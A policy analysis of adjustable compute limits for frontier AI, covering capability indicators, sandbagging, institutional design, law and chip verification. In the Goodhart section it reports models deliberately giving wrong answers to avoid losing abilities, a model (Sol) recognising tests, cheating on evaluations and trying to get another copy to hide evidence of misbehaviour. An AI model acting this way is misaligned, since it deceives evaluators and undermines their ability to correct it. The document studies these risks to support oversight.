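OpenAI would base its "evolving limits" partly on perplexity, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Engineers track it during pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and can often forecast it from much smaller training runs. A regulator might therefore get a warning before the model exists, which the other capability measures can't provide.

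*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, reports a log perplexity on OpenAI's internal code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to produce what he calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at the earlier levels. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities.

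He lists four problems with perplexity as a measure: developers use different data, it doesn't correspond to any task people care about, it misses advances made after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach.

The third problem is serious. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. By Lee's figures, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours over the same period, largely because developers taught models to reason at length before answering. An allowance based only on perplexity would hardly have changed while the horizon grew about 90-fold.

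Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each may cut text into tokens of different lengths. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well. One uses tokens that average four bytes (a byte is roughly one character) and has a log-perplexity of 0.80. The other uses five-byte tokens, and its log-perplexity is 1.00 because each token contains more to predict. A limit of 0.80 would stop the first developer, while the second would appear to be far from the limit. Dividing each score by the average number of bytes per token removes the difference, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggests reporting scores this way. Microsoft has published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which is comparable with OpenAI's figures only because Microsoft uses the same tokens and OpenAI let it use the same test data.

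It is hard to say how much a given improvement matters because the lowest error any model could reach is unknown. If the text is so unpredictable that no model could get below 0.60, moving from 0.80 to 0.70 removes half of the avoidable error. If the minimum is 0.30, the same move removes only a fifth.

Pachocki's proposal, like Altman and Brockman's, leaves the details open. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that it sets no first limit or date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) says it doesn't specify what safety milestone must be met to pass the limit or who would verify it.

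### Incidents and expert estimates

Incident counts record what has gone wrong, such as a model breaking out of a test environment, but they depend heavily on reporting. Suppose developers have 40 incidents one year and report half of them, so the regulator counts 20. The next year they have 60 and report a quarter. The regulator now counts 15, and a formula based on the count would loosen the allowance even though incidents have risen by half.

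If each reported incident lowered a company's allowance, companies would have a reason to report fewer incidents. Two American bills would make some reporting compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the AI Incident Reporting Act would cover models that companies use only internally, according to Fist and colleagues. A regulator could also cut a company's allowance when it hides an incident but not when it reports one promptly. Even if companies reported every incident, the reports would come too late to prevent a catastrophe that no smaller incident preceded.

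Expert estimates of the probability of catastrophe concern the danger itself and can cover future risks. Lifland and colleagues suggest giving several outside assessors the same access as employees and taking a weighted average of their estimates, using the same weights for every company.

The difficulty is that experts disagree widely, as the survey that Koh and Sanguanmoo cite shows. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median forecaster with a strong track record gave 0.38%, and months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap.

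Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and the ceiling is 1%. Their average is 3.7%, so the company is far over the ceiling, but their median is 1%, so it complies. If the assessor who estimated 10% is replaced by another who estimates 0.1%, the average drops to 0.4%. The choice of assessors could matter more than anything the company does, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check their estimates against.

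No candidate meets all four requirements:

| Indicator | Tracks danger | Arrives in time | Hard to manipulate | Comparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Partly | After training | Fairly, if some tests are private | Fairly, between revisions |
| Task horizon | Partly | After training | No | In principle, but very noisy |
| Single benchmark | Seldom | After training | No | Only with the same harness |
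| AI's share of research | Closely, for self-improvement | Yes | No | No |
| Perplexity | Loosely | During training | Fairly, but later training can bypass it | Only with the same text and units |
| Incident count | For familiar harms | Often too late | No | Only with equal reporting |
| Expert estimates | Directly, if accurate | Yes | Depends on the assessors | Only with the same assessors |

### Goodhart's law and deliberate underperformance

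In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. This became known as Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." Benchmark scores track capability reasonably well while developers have no reason to distort them, but an allowance tied to those scores would give developers a reason to do so.

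Developers normally want high capability scores because they attract customers, but they would want low ones if high scores reduced their compute allowance. They could test a model with a poor harness, or train it to fail at the tasks the regulator watches. A company can't easily advertise a model as the best in the world while telling the regulator that it is mediocre, but this check doesn't apply to models it only uses internally.

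Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming in a test. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution only then. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

An AI model might also underperform without its developer's knowledge. In a 2024 experiment by the British testing group Apollo Research, some models deliberately gave wrong answers after reading that a high score in arithmetic would lead developers to remove their abilities. An allowance would create a similar situation if a model learned that a high score would lead to limits on its successors.

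To sandbag selectively, a model has to recognise that it is in a test. METR saw Sol show "substantial situational awareness" and reason about the test environment. Incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects models to become still more aware of tests as they improve. None of this shows that Sol held back, and its cheating would have raised its score if METR had accepted it. But models' ability to recognise tests seems to be growing.

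Good behaviour in tests could become harder to interpret. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. METR says it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection.

### Remedies and their limits

Private tests keep developers from training on the questions, or from training a model to fail them. But outsiders can't easily check a secret test for mistakes, and the test becomes less secret each time a developer runs it on their own computers. Keeping a test private also doesn't stop a model from finding the answers in the test environment.

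Lifland and colleagues think auditors could catch most cases of a model deliberately underperforming. The auditors would briefly train the model further on the tasks it appears to fail. A little training should quickly bring out a hidden ability, whereas a model without the ability would need much more. AI auditors would also search the company's research records for signs that it had trained the model to fail. The extra training works best on tasks whose correct answers the auditors know, which may exclude the hardest research problems.

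Several indicators are harder to manipulate than one. Suppose each of three tests independently gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. A majority of them is wrong about 10% of the time. A rule that cuts the allowance after any single alarm would miss a real danger less than 1% of the time, but would raise a false alarm 49% of the time. Since allowing too much compute may be far worse than allowing too little, a regulator might accept some of those false alarms, perhaps by making a smaller cut after a single alarm. These figures don't hold if the errors have a common cause. For example, a model that recognises all three tests and underperforms in each would cause them all to miss the danger.

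Independent evaluators can check a company's own figures. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration overall, which outsiders couldn't have established. But METR needed eleven weeks at the company, longer than the 60-day wait Amodei suggests for new models, and couldn't narrow the answer much. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but says the details could show other developers how to go faster.

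OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post about Sol. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A regulator that set allowances would need evaluators who can report everything to it, even if the public sees less.

The law could also reduce the allowance when data is missing, so that a company gains nothing by withholding it. It might cut the allowance by 10% for each month without a valid test, or use the unfavourable end of the confidence interval. Under METR's standard treatment of cheating, the second option would use 40 hours for Sol instead of 11.3, and the gentle formula would give 800 units instead of 982. OpenAI would then have a reason to help METR get a more precise result.

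Such a rule can also punish a company for the evaluator's problems. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, the interval reached 11,400 hours, for which the gentle formula gives a negative allowance. This is partly because METR has too few long tasks, which a developer can't fix. The rule would need a minimum allowance and a quick way to replace a test that no longer works. It should also depend on what the evaluators receive. If it counted public redactions as missing data, companies would have to choose between losing compute and publishing their methods for rivals to copy.

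## Who sets the allowance and who may change it

No indicator is good enough to set an allowance by itself. Somebody has to choose the first allowance, replace tests that stop working and decide what to do when the evidence is unclear. Legislators could do this themselves or leave it to an executive agency, an independent board, a treaty body or the developers.

### Five possible setters

A legislature has the best claim to make a decision that affects the whole economy. The Institute for Progress argues that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy and power to move resources on this scale. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, also says that no single lab should decide the pace of AI.

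But legislatures are usually slow, except in a crisis. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of September 2001, but took almost two years after the collapse of Lehman Brothers to pass the Dodd-Frank Act on banking. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats from January. That is four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate on a contested bill, and the president could still veto a bill that passed. A legislature is therefore better suited to choosing the goal, and limiting what others may do in pursuit of it, than to resetting the allowance every few months.

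An executive agency can hire specialists and act sooner. The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests AI models. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, and thinks the government lacks the institutions to keep up with automated AI research. But an agency answers to the president, so a new president can reverse its policy, as happened when one administration issued the AI diffusion rule and the next abandoned it.

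An independent board whose members serve fixed terms is harder to replace after an election. Since 1997 the British government has set an inflation target and a committee at the Bank of England has set interest rates to meet it. Legislators could likewise decide how much risk is acceptable and leave a board of experts to set the compute allowance. In the United States, such a board might not stay independent. In 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump keep members of two independent boards out of office while they challenged their dismissals.

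Rival countries that limit each other would need a treaty body, which can act quickly if the treaty gives it enough power. Under the Montreal Protocol, two thirds of the members, including a majority of both developed and developing countries, can change the timetable for a gas the treaty already covers. The change binds every member about six months later without ratification. An agreement between the United States and China couldn't easily copy this, because each country would have a veto. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that a shared fear of AI doesn't settle who sets the thresholds, and that a formal treaty also needs the US Senate's consent.

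The developers know most about their own models and could act within days. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have all frontier developers pause certain work whenever one of them finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But nobody elected the developers, they have a financial interest in a loose limit, and any of them can leave a voluntary agreement. Lifland and colleagues warn that a single company's departure could lead all the others to resume racing.

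| Setter | Expertise | Speed | Legitimacy | Main sources of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Low | Often years, but weeks in a crisis | High | Voters and donors |
| Executive agency | Moderate, if well funded | Weeks to two years | Moderate | The president and the industry |
| Independent board | High, if well funded | Weeks | Moderate, if legislators set the goal | The industry and whoever appoints its members |
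| Treaty body | Moderate | Months, or never if members can veto | High among members | Rival governments |
| Developers | High | Days | Low | Investors and competitors |

### Rules and discretion

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that even an honest, well-informed government can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by binding itself to a rule. One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer nobody to live. It announces that it won't build dams there. People expect it to give in once there are houses to protect, so they build houses, and building the dams then becomes the government's best choice.

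An allowance can fail in the same way. Suppose a regulator promises to cut the national allowance from 200 units to 100 if a test raises an alarm. Leaving it at 200 after an alarm would cause an expected $6 billion of harm. The cut would cost $4 billion if developers had planned for it, but $8 billion if they had built data centres for 200 units.

A regulator who compares costs and benefits when the cut is due would make it in the first case and back down in the second. Developers can predict this, so they build for 200 units and the regulator never makes the cut. Even without hidden evidence or bribery, society loses $6 billion instead of the $4 billion it would have lost if developers had believed the promise.

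Lobbying and elections make the promise even less believable. Before the 1972 election, President Nixon pressed the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Arthur Burns, to keep interest rates low, although the Fed was formally independent. Fatima Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint, similarly argues that an "adaptive" institution is a discretionary one, always open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it". In AI, that party is usually the developer.

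One remedy is a formula that cuts the allowance automatically unless legislators vote to stop it. Developers then have more reason to expect the cut. But if they overbuild anyway, the cut will cost $8 billion and prevent $6 billion of harm, so legislators may well suspend the formula.

Another remedy, which Kenneth Rogoff suggested for central banks in 1985, is to appoint someone who dislikes inflation more than the government does. A compute board that counted every dollar of harm as $1.50 would value the harm in the example at $9 billion, so it would make the cut even at a cost of $8 billion. Developers who knew this would prepare, and the cut would then cost only $4 billion. Such a board would also cut too often, since it would accept a cost of $4 billion to prevent $3 billion of harm.

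A promised cut is also easier to believe if the allowance covers only capability research, because the cut costs less when developers can still use the chips to serve customers.

### Why a compute breach is easier to prove

Lifland and colleagues thought in August that a well-run risk ceiling would be better than a compute limit, but they have a political reason for limiting compute instead, which is that they think corruption would be easier to catch. If a company may use 5% of its compute for capability research and uses 12%, its records can show the breach, even if officials take bribes to ignore it. Under a risk ceiling of 1% a month, an assessor could rate a company the government favours at 0.8% when an honest estimate would be 1.2%. Nobody could prove bias, because honest experts disagree by much more than that.

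They add that a compute rule applies to all frontier companies equally, so a government can't easily use it to punish a company it dislikes. This advantage partly depends on how the allowance adjusts. If every company's limit changes with the best model in the industry, officials have few chances to single one out. If each company's allowance depends on its own test results, officials could choose tests that a disfavoured company is likely to fail.

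The main reply is that compliance with a rule can be easy to prove even when the rule restricts companies at the wrong time or by the wrong amount. Lifland and colleagues concede that constant shares add most of the delay too early, and a 5% limit treats a company that has just caught its model sabotaging research the same as one with excellent controls. A regulator could keep the compute rule as the main limit and give assessors a narrow power to order a company to withdraw a particular model. Assessors' judgments would then affect a few cases instead of determining every company's budget.

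### What American law allows now

Lifland and colleagues believe that the US government could require companies to slow down almost immediately, though some of their proposals might need approval from Congress. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post disagreed, arguing that no existing statute mentions compute allocation or limits on training, so the president would have to stretch either the Defense Production Act or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

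The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence. During the Korean War, officials used it to limit how much steel, copper and aluminium civilian manufacturers could have, to free metal for weapons. The reader's description of the act as a tool for raising factory output, which a compute limit would reverse, is therefore incomplete. Before using the act to control the general civilian market, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption to that market. An order moving chips from chatbots to military work might meet these conditions, but a cap that leaves chips idle fits them poorly.

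President Biden used the act for AI in 2023, but only its power to demand information. His order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, describes this as the first compute threshold in force anywhere. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office.

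The emergency powers act of 1977 covers threats that come wholly or largely from abroad, and transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest. It might support a limit on renting chips to Chinese companies, but it is much harder to apply to a Californian company that trains its own model on its own chips. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the act doesn't authorise tariffs, which suggests that the justices won't read it broadly.

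Any attempt to read a compute limit into an old statute would also face the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before the executive claims a power of vast economic and political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected a plan that set emission limits so low that power companies would have had to move from coal to gas and renewable energy. Limiting emissions was part of the agency's ordinary work, but the Court found no clear permission to reshape the industry that way.

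Only three of the six justices in the majority in the tariff case relied on the doctrine, so it overstates the ruling to say that it extended the doctrine to the president's own actions and to foreign affairs. It is therefore uncertain how far the doctrine would apply in a real AI emergency, and a president might impose a limit first and defend it in court later.

A new statute would avoid most of this uncertainty. Congress can let an agency adjust a number as long as the law gives it an "intelligible principle" to follow, such as keeping the chance of catastrophe below a stated level. The reader estimates that getting from a bill to an enforceable rule would take four to six years, including 12 to 24 months for the agency to publish a draft, take comments and answer them. That may be too pessimistic, because agencies can skip the comment period for good cause and Congress could write the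 first allowance into the statute. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects pressure for laws on frontier models, but calls their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

### An adjustable number in European law

The European Union already has a compute threshold that officials can change. Article 51 of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and requires the European Commission to amend this threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* argues that any compute threshold needs an updating mechanism because algorithms and hardware improve.

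The Commission has to consult experts from the member states before it changes the number. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. An objection from either blocks the change. Either can revoke the Commission's power to make changes at any time. That power runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either opposes renewal.

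The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it, including after a warning from a panel of scientists. If a model is above the threshold, its developer can argue that it is less dangerous than would be expected from its compute. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a new assessment after six months.

Much of this procedure would suit an adjustable allowance, but the threshold only determines which developers have extra duties. The Commission couldn't use its power to turn the threshold into a ceiling, because European law reserves the essential elements of an act for legislators. The procedure may also be too slow. Lifland and colleagues give an example in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months. Even if the Commission acted on the first day, waiting for objections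 would take three to six of those months.

### Agreements among developers

American antitrust law is a serious obstacle to an allowance that companies set together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as a bare agreement to restrict output, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

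The law firm Holland & Knight advises that a court would view a joint promise to slow capability development very differently from joint funding of safety research in which each company sets its own timetable. An agreed compute limit is much closer to the joint promise, and a safety motive may not make it lawful. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an American engineering society's defense of its ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that this was an argument against competition itself, which only Congress could accept.

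*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI. The complaint relies on their public statements, and calling for a slowdown is very different from agreeing on one. But plaintiffs who win such cases can collect three times their losses.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption. Officials have been sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says that Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for safety cooperation and has offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. OpenAI's chief lobbyist also sees no need for a waiver to talk about safety,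 according to the Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Neither statement means that companies could agree on a compute cap.

Existing safe harbours cover only part of what an allowance would need:

- A 2014 policy statement lets companies share technical warnings about cyberattacks. Mondaq notes that it doesn't necessarily settle whether they may coordinate the pace of development.
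- The Justice Department can review a plan and say whether it intends to sue. This doesn't stop private lawsuits.
- A federal statute on joint research limits the damages that registered ventures face. Holland & Knight consider its protection partial.
- The Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably work. Officials used this power for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic, but it is untested for slowing a technology.

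European authorities have accepted an output restriction for the public good at least once. In 2000 the European Commission approved an agreement in which nearly all makers of washing machines stopped producing the least energy-efficient models. Buyers would recover the higher price of efficient machines through lower electricity bills. AI developers would find it harder to show that a compute limit benefits their customers, because the benefit would be avoiding a catastrophe.

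The simplest solution is for a legislature to impose the allowance. A company that obeys a law isn't conspiring with its competitors, and American companies are generally free to lobby for such a law together.

### Incumbents and state power

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want limits because limits would protect them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, says a request for both regulation and an antitrust exemption greatly alarms him. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objects to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies". In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse.

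The suspicion that an allowance entrenches incumbents has some economic logic. Suppose the leading company gets twice as much capability from each unit of compute as a challenger does. Without a limit, the challenger can catch up by using twice as much compute. If both have the same allowance and already use all of it, the challenger can catch up only by finding better methods. A cap that restricts only the largest companies helps those still below it, which can keep growing while the leaders can't. Whether an allowance entrenches incumbents depends on how many companies it binds and on who pays for the tests and audits.

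Others fear the state more than the companies. Officials who set allowances could reward a company that supports the government or exempt secret military projects. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi supports pacing but concedes that it lets some group of people steer the world's future and that there are reasons to worry about this. But unlimited development carries a similar danger. The Institute for Progress warns that a company that automates its research could keep much stronger models for itself than those it sells.

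The institute's doubts about slowing AI come partly from the risk that governments would do it badly. It proposes that any measure taken now to prepare for pacing should meet five criteria:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little, or has clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its risks prove unlikely.
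- It doesn't systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries.
- It doesn't create a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

These criteria are hard for an allowance to meet. A limit on capability research does better on the first two than a limit on all chips, because it still lets companies serve customers. The third favours a trigger over a limit that starts immediately. The fourth is hard for any country to meet alone, since its own developers slow down while foreign ones don't. The fifth counts against adjustable allowances in particular, because whoever has the power to adjust the limit can misuse it.

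The institute's own recommendation is much weaker than an allowance. CAISI would write guidelines with risk thresholds, and officials would consider moving resources away from automated AI research if one were crossed. Officials would have little power to abuse, but companies would therefore have little reason to expect a cut. The institute still wants the planning done early because it fears that a frightened public might otherwise demand cruder measures, such as a ban on new data centres.

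### Safeguards against misuse

Legislators could give the setter limited discretion by publishing a default formula in the law and requiring written reasons for any departure from it. Each departure might lapse after 90 days unless the legislature confirmed it. Khan notes that American administrative law already requires public comment and a reasoned basis when an agency changes binding rules. Such requirements make capture harder and help companies plan.

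A limit on the size of each change would reduce what lobbyists could gain from any one decision. Since allowing too much compute may do more damage than allowing too little, the limit could be tighter for increases than for cuts. Suppose the setter may halve the allowance at once but raise it by at most 10% a quarter. After a cut from 1,000 units to 500, it would take two years to get back to 1,000. That delay is reasonable if the cut followed a real warning, but much too long if the cut was prompted by a faulty test.

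Companies therefore need a quick way to appeal. A small tribunal with technical staff could decide within 30 days whether the evaluator had made a mistake and, if so, restore the whole allowance at once. The cut should stay in force during the appeal, because otherwise companies would appeal just to gain another month of training. To keep the tribunal from setting allowances itself, the law could let it correct measurement errors but not reconsider how much risk is acceptable.

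Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider powers they have granted. A bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would override state AI laws for only three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). But if a compute limit expired, opponents could end it by blocking renewal. Legislators could instead let only the setter's discretion expire, leaving the published formula in force. A government would then have to win a new vote to keep adjusting the allowance by judgment, but the limit would stay in place without one.

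The last safeguard is to separate the people who measure the danger from those who set the allowance. Anyone who does both can avoid an unpopular cut by choosing an easier test. To keep evaluators independent of companies too, the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* suggests using federally funded research centres. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers' money. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

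OpenAI's blueprint would give CAISI, the evaluator, little power. CAISI would test the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but the developer would decide whether to release them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that the testing requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

Fishing shows how much the evaluator's powers matter. Scientists advise European ministers on safe catch limits, but the limits ministers set from 2001 to 2015 averaged about 20% above that advice. In the United States, regional councils that include people from the fishing industry propose the limits, but since 2006 the law has forbidden them to exceed the level their scientific committee recommends. A compute law could similarly let evaluators set a maximum and let the board choose any allowance below it.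 Companies would then lobby the evaluators harder, so the evaluators would need the same fixed terms and secure funding as the board.

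## Checking compliance at home and between rival countries

A government that limits its own companies' compute can demand their records, question their staff and fine them for lying. It has none of these powers over a rival government, so an agreement between the two can cover only what each lets the other see. In both cases, the design of the allowance determines what inspectors have to find out.

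### What inspectors need to know

Counting and locating chips is the easiest part of checking compliance. Measuring how much the chips are used is harder, and telling whether they are training a model or running one is harder still. Judging whether a research project makes models safer or more capable is the hardest, since many projects do both.

| Allowance | What inspectors have to establish |
|---|---|
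| Chips held, or permits to build chips | How many chips there are, and where |
| Total use per year | The number of chips and how much they run |
| Size of each training run | Both of these, which work is training, and which runs belong together |
| Minimum share for customers | How much of the use serves genuine outside customers |
| Limit on capability research | What each research project is for |

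A count of chips also gives an upper bound on how much computing a site can have done. A thousand H100s running at full speed all year perform about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so an inspector who finds only a thousand at a site knows that nobody trained a 10^26 FLOP model there that year. The count is much less informative for a company with 100,000 H100s, which could do that training run in a month and spend the other eleven serving customers.

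To check whether a company has devoted the required minimum share of its compute to customers, auditors would need customer account and payment records as well as hardware measurements. Distinguishing training from inference isn't enough, because capability research uses inference too.

### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement of an international agreement into three tasks for governments: tracking new chips, finding undeclared existing chips, and monitoring declared ones.

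Tracking new chips is the most promising of these, because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A register could track each chip from the factory to the scrapyard. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to the way inspectors account for nuclear material. Physical checks need no new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that international inspectors could start at once by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed.

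The existing stock of chips is a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Epoch had located the buildings housing only about 15% of the total, but it was looking only for large sites.

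Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track where its chips are, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. Location tracking can show that a chip has moved, but not what it is computing.

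How easily inspectors can find a hidden site depends on its size. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions and the time each site would need to reach the two ceilings discussed earlier, 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, if its chips ran at 40% of their rated speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer sees | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large data centre | 7 hours | 10 months |
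| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on an oddly small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 800 years |

Aguirre's high ceiling is much easier to enforce than the low one that Scher and colleagues propose. Breaking the high ceiling within a year takes about 80,000 H100s, which are hard to hide. A site with 1,000 H100s could break the low ceiling in a month, and from above it could be mistaken for a hospital.

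Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above 10 MW and that detection gets much worse below that. The evidence for this boundary is thin, coming mainly from one classifier of satellite images that found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may do better, but these results assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined government might conceal one with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

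If a compute ceiling falls to keep pace with algorithmic efficiency, inspectors can no longer rely on satellites to find the buildings they are looking for. A good register of new chips helps because it stops a hidden stock from growing. Inspectors would then have to search thoroughly only once, when the agreement begins.

### Measuring what the chips do

Cloud companies already meter their customers' use to bill them, so their records are the cheapest evidence to collect. The American rental rule relies on these records to some extent. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, officials will treat any data centre that doesn't answer questions about its customers as potentially in violation. But a bill only shows how many hours a customer rented, and auditors can't tell from it what the hours were used for. A developer that owns its data centres keeps its own records,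 so auditors would have to compare them with electricity bills and chip purchases.

Measuring the electric current a chip draws is a way to check its workload from outside the chip. Training and inference draw power in different patterns, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes two ways to use the difference. One is to teach a classifier to recognize training. In earlier studies, classifiers distinguished training from inference with 97% accuracy using the current, and with 98% using measurements from the chip itself. But a classifier may fail on chips it hasn't seen, or on a disguise its designers didn't expect. The other way is to record the patterns of permitted work on the operator's own chips and raise an alarm when the current departs from them, which requires no examples of forbidden work.

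When violations are rare, a monitor with 97% accuracy can raise more false alarms than real ones. Suppose it watches 1,000 clusters, ten of which are secretly training, and it is wrong 3% of the time in either direction. It will flag about 10 clusters that are training and 30 that aren't. Training runs last for weeks, so repeated readings would soon separate the two groups if the errors were random. Repeated readings wouldn't help much against an operator who had found a disguise that works every time.

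A more ambitious system monitors the traffic between machines. Training a large model makes thousands of chips exchange results continually, whereas serving customers requires much less communication per chip. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes tapping the network cables, recording the traffic and repeating some of the declared work to check whether the results match. Each country would repeat the work on computers that it trusts, and the two would compare the answers without releasing the underlying data.

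Inspectors would have to repeat only a small sample of the entries. If a secret training run requires the operator to falsify 300 entries, and inspectors choose 1% of all entries at random, the chance of catching at least one false entry is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This assumes that every false entry fails when inspectors repeat it, and that the taps cover every cable. The system's main attraction is that engineers could fit it to existing data centres. In June 2026, however, it was still a design in a working paper that invited objections from experts.

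Chips could also track or limit their own use. A counter inside each chip might record its operations, or the chip might stop working unless it receives a fresh licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls counting operations on the chip the most technically ambitious monitoring proposal. One licensing design would spread about 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, taking up less than 1% of an H100's area. But most such designs would cover only future chips, and a country has to trust that nobody tampered with those chips during manufacture. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, from Oxford, finds that no single technique protects well enough against such tampering.

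The most thorough assessment of these tools, also from Oxford, is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They judged that governments could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. One workable scheme would need special monitoring hardware in each data centre, plus a separate data centre that both sides trust to analyse the results confidentially. Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can train large models across many small sites and that armies will want to keep their AI secret. But even if the five years of work had started in 2025, it would finish in 2030, and Lifland and colleagues' median forecasts for when strict limits should begin range from 2027 to 2030.

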